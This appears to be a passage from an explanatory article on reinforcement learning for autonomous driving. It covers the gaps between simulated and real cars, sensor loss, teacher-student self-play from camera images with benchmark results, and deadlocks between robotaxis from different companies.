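Even a simulator that modelled human drivers perfectly would leave out much of a real car's physical behaviour. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) lists five properties that matter for a wave-smoothing car: mass, air resistance, engine power, engine response time and tyre grip. With 20 percent more mass, the same engine force produces about 17 percent less acceleration. Grip matters even more in an emergency. To stop from 20 m/s, a car needs about 29 metres on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, but about 51 metres on a wet road with a coefficient of 0.4.

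With cruise control, the policy doesn't have to account for some of these differences, because the manufacturer's software works out how much throttle or braking a speed setting requires. But cruise control also adds a delay. The acceleration policy was trained as if the car reached the commanded acceleration instantly. For the cruise-control policy, the consortium built an approximate model of how the car responds to new settings and used it in training, but on Monday the real cars still responded late.

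Sensors can fail more abruptly. The controller on the Toyota computes the highest speed from which it could still stop safely if the car ahead braked as hard as it can:

v_safe = √(2b · (s − s₀ + u²/(2B)))

Here s is the gap, s₀ is a minimum clearance, u is the speed of the car ahead, and b and B are the maximum braking rates of the rear and front cars. If b and B are both 6 m/s², s₀ is 4 metres, s is 20 metres and u is 15 m/s, the safe speed is about 20 m/s. If the radar loses the car ahead and the software sets s to 100 metres with u unchanged, the calculated safe speed rises to 37 m/s and the Toyota accelerates towards the car ahead.

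Hayat and colleagues' radar lost track of the car ahead several times during the experiment. Hills, curves and the radar's limited range can cause this. Their controller tolerates delays and small measurement errors in theory, but they found that it needed a separate procedure for a lost signal. A learned policy has the same weakness if the car ahead never disappeared from its sensors in training.

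### Self-play with camera images

Self-play policies such as Gigaflow's take lists of nearby road users as input rather than camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, by Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), describes a way to teach self-play driving to a network that works from camera images:

1. A small "teacher" policy learns by self-play from exact positions, much as in Gigaflow. It trains for 25 billion steps on scenes from nuPlan.
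2. A larger "student" network drives every car in a simulator called Gigapixel, which draws vehicles and people as plain boxes. In each situation, the teacher drives on from the same point in a parallel copy of the simulation, and the student learns to plan the path that the teacher took.
3. The researchers pair real photographs with box drawings of the same scenes. They retrain only the part of the student that processes images, until it produces nearly the same internal signals for both, and leave the part that plans the path unchanged.

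Training with a teacher takes much less computation. In a comparison with a smaller network, the student needed about 3,000 times fewer steps to reach a given level of driving than a network that learned from images by trial and error.

Rowe and colleagues tested the result in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real places from recordings and produces realistic camera images. Its score combines progress, safety and comfort, and higher is better. The table compares students with networks of the same design that learned by imitating human drivers. Some plan a single path, while others generate 64 and select one.

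| Network and training | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One path, imitation | 60.3 | 8.0 | 11.5 | 25.8 | 20.7 |
| One path, self-play | 65.8 | 38.8 | 13.1 | 24.6 | 33.2 |
| 64 paths, imitation | 73.3 | 34.6 | 18.8 | 32.5 | 35.7 |
| 64 paths, imitation with extra recovery data | 64.8 | 50.3 | 16.8 | 25.8 | 38.1 |
| 64 paths, self-play | 67.4 | 51.9 | 19.1 | 21.6 | 38.5 |

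Self-play clearly helps the simpler network. For the network with 64 paths, self-play beats imitation by 2.8 points, and this lead almost disappears when the imitator also trains on examples of recovering from mistakes. Even the best network completes only half of its routes on average.

Matching photographs to box drawings in the third step was essential. Without the requirement for similar internal signals, the one-path student's score fell from 33.2 to 18.5 points. It fell to 15.8 when the planning part could change as well.

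In the extreme scenes, where other cars try to cause a crash, the self-play network with 64 paths did worse than the imitator. Rowe and colleagues found that it tended to yield and get stuck, while the imitator often escaped by driving fast. When the self-play network collided, its average speed was 1.95 m/s, compared with 5.27 m/s for the imitator. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a car moving at the imitator's average collision speed would have about seven times as much energy as the same car at the self-play network's.

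Another limitation is that the teacher receives information about objects no camera could show. If a child is hidden behind a van, the teacher brakes. The student receives almost the same image whether or not the child is there, so it cannot learn when to copy the braking. It would need to learn to slow down near any van that could hide someone, but a teacher with perfect information does not need to do this and so gives the student no examples of it. The box drawings also leave out debris, weather and lighting.

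All of these results come from simulation or recorded data. HUGSIM tests whether a policy works with realistic images, but its traffic is simulated and no physical car carries out the plan. The Tartu researchers hope to put a self-play policy on a real car, which would test the method outside simulation.

### Robotaxis that meet each other

Robotaxis drive in ordinary traffic with real sensors, and they increasingly meet cars that run other companies' software. In a personal blog post, *First Robotaxi Triell*, Herger (2026) describes pedestrians filming a standoff between a Zoox, a Waymo and a Tesla Cybercab. Herger writes that the companies trained their vehicles to deal with erratic human drivers, but that other robotaxis are erratic in a different way.

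The post does not establish why the cars stopped or show that reinforcement learning was responsible, so the incident is not evidence that a self-play policy failed. It does show that cars from different developers can get in each other's way, but one video is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

Simple rules that each work well alone can produce such a standoff. Suppose every car waits three seconds at a blocked junction, edges forward, and stops again if another car moves. Three cars that arrive together will all edge forward and stop, over and over. Random waiting times would break the deadlock. If each car moves with a probability of one third in each round, exactly one of them moves in 3 × ⅓ × (⅔)² = 44 percent of rounds, so the first car usually leaves within two or three rounds.

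A policy trained among its own copies could learn one way of taking turns, but a competitor's car may use a different one. A company can simulate millions of encounters between copies of its own software. To do the same with a competitor's cars, it would need the competitor's software or a good model of it. Recordings of those cars would be out of date after the competitor's next update.
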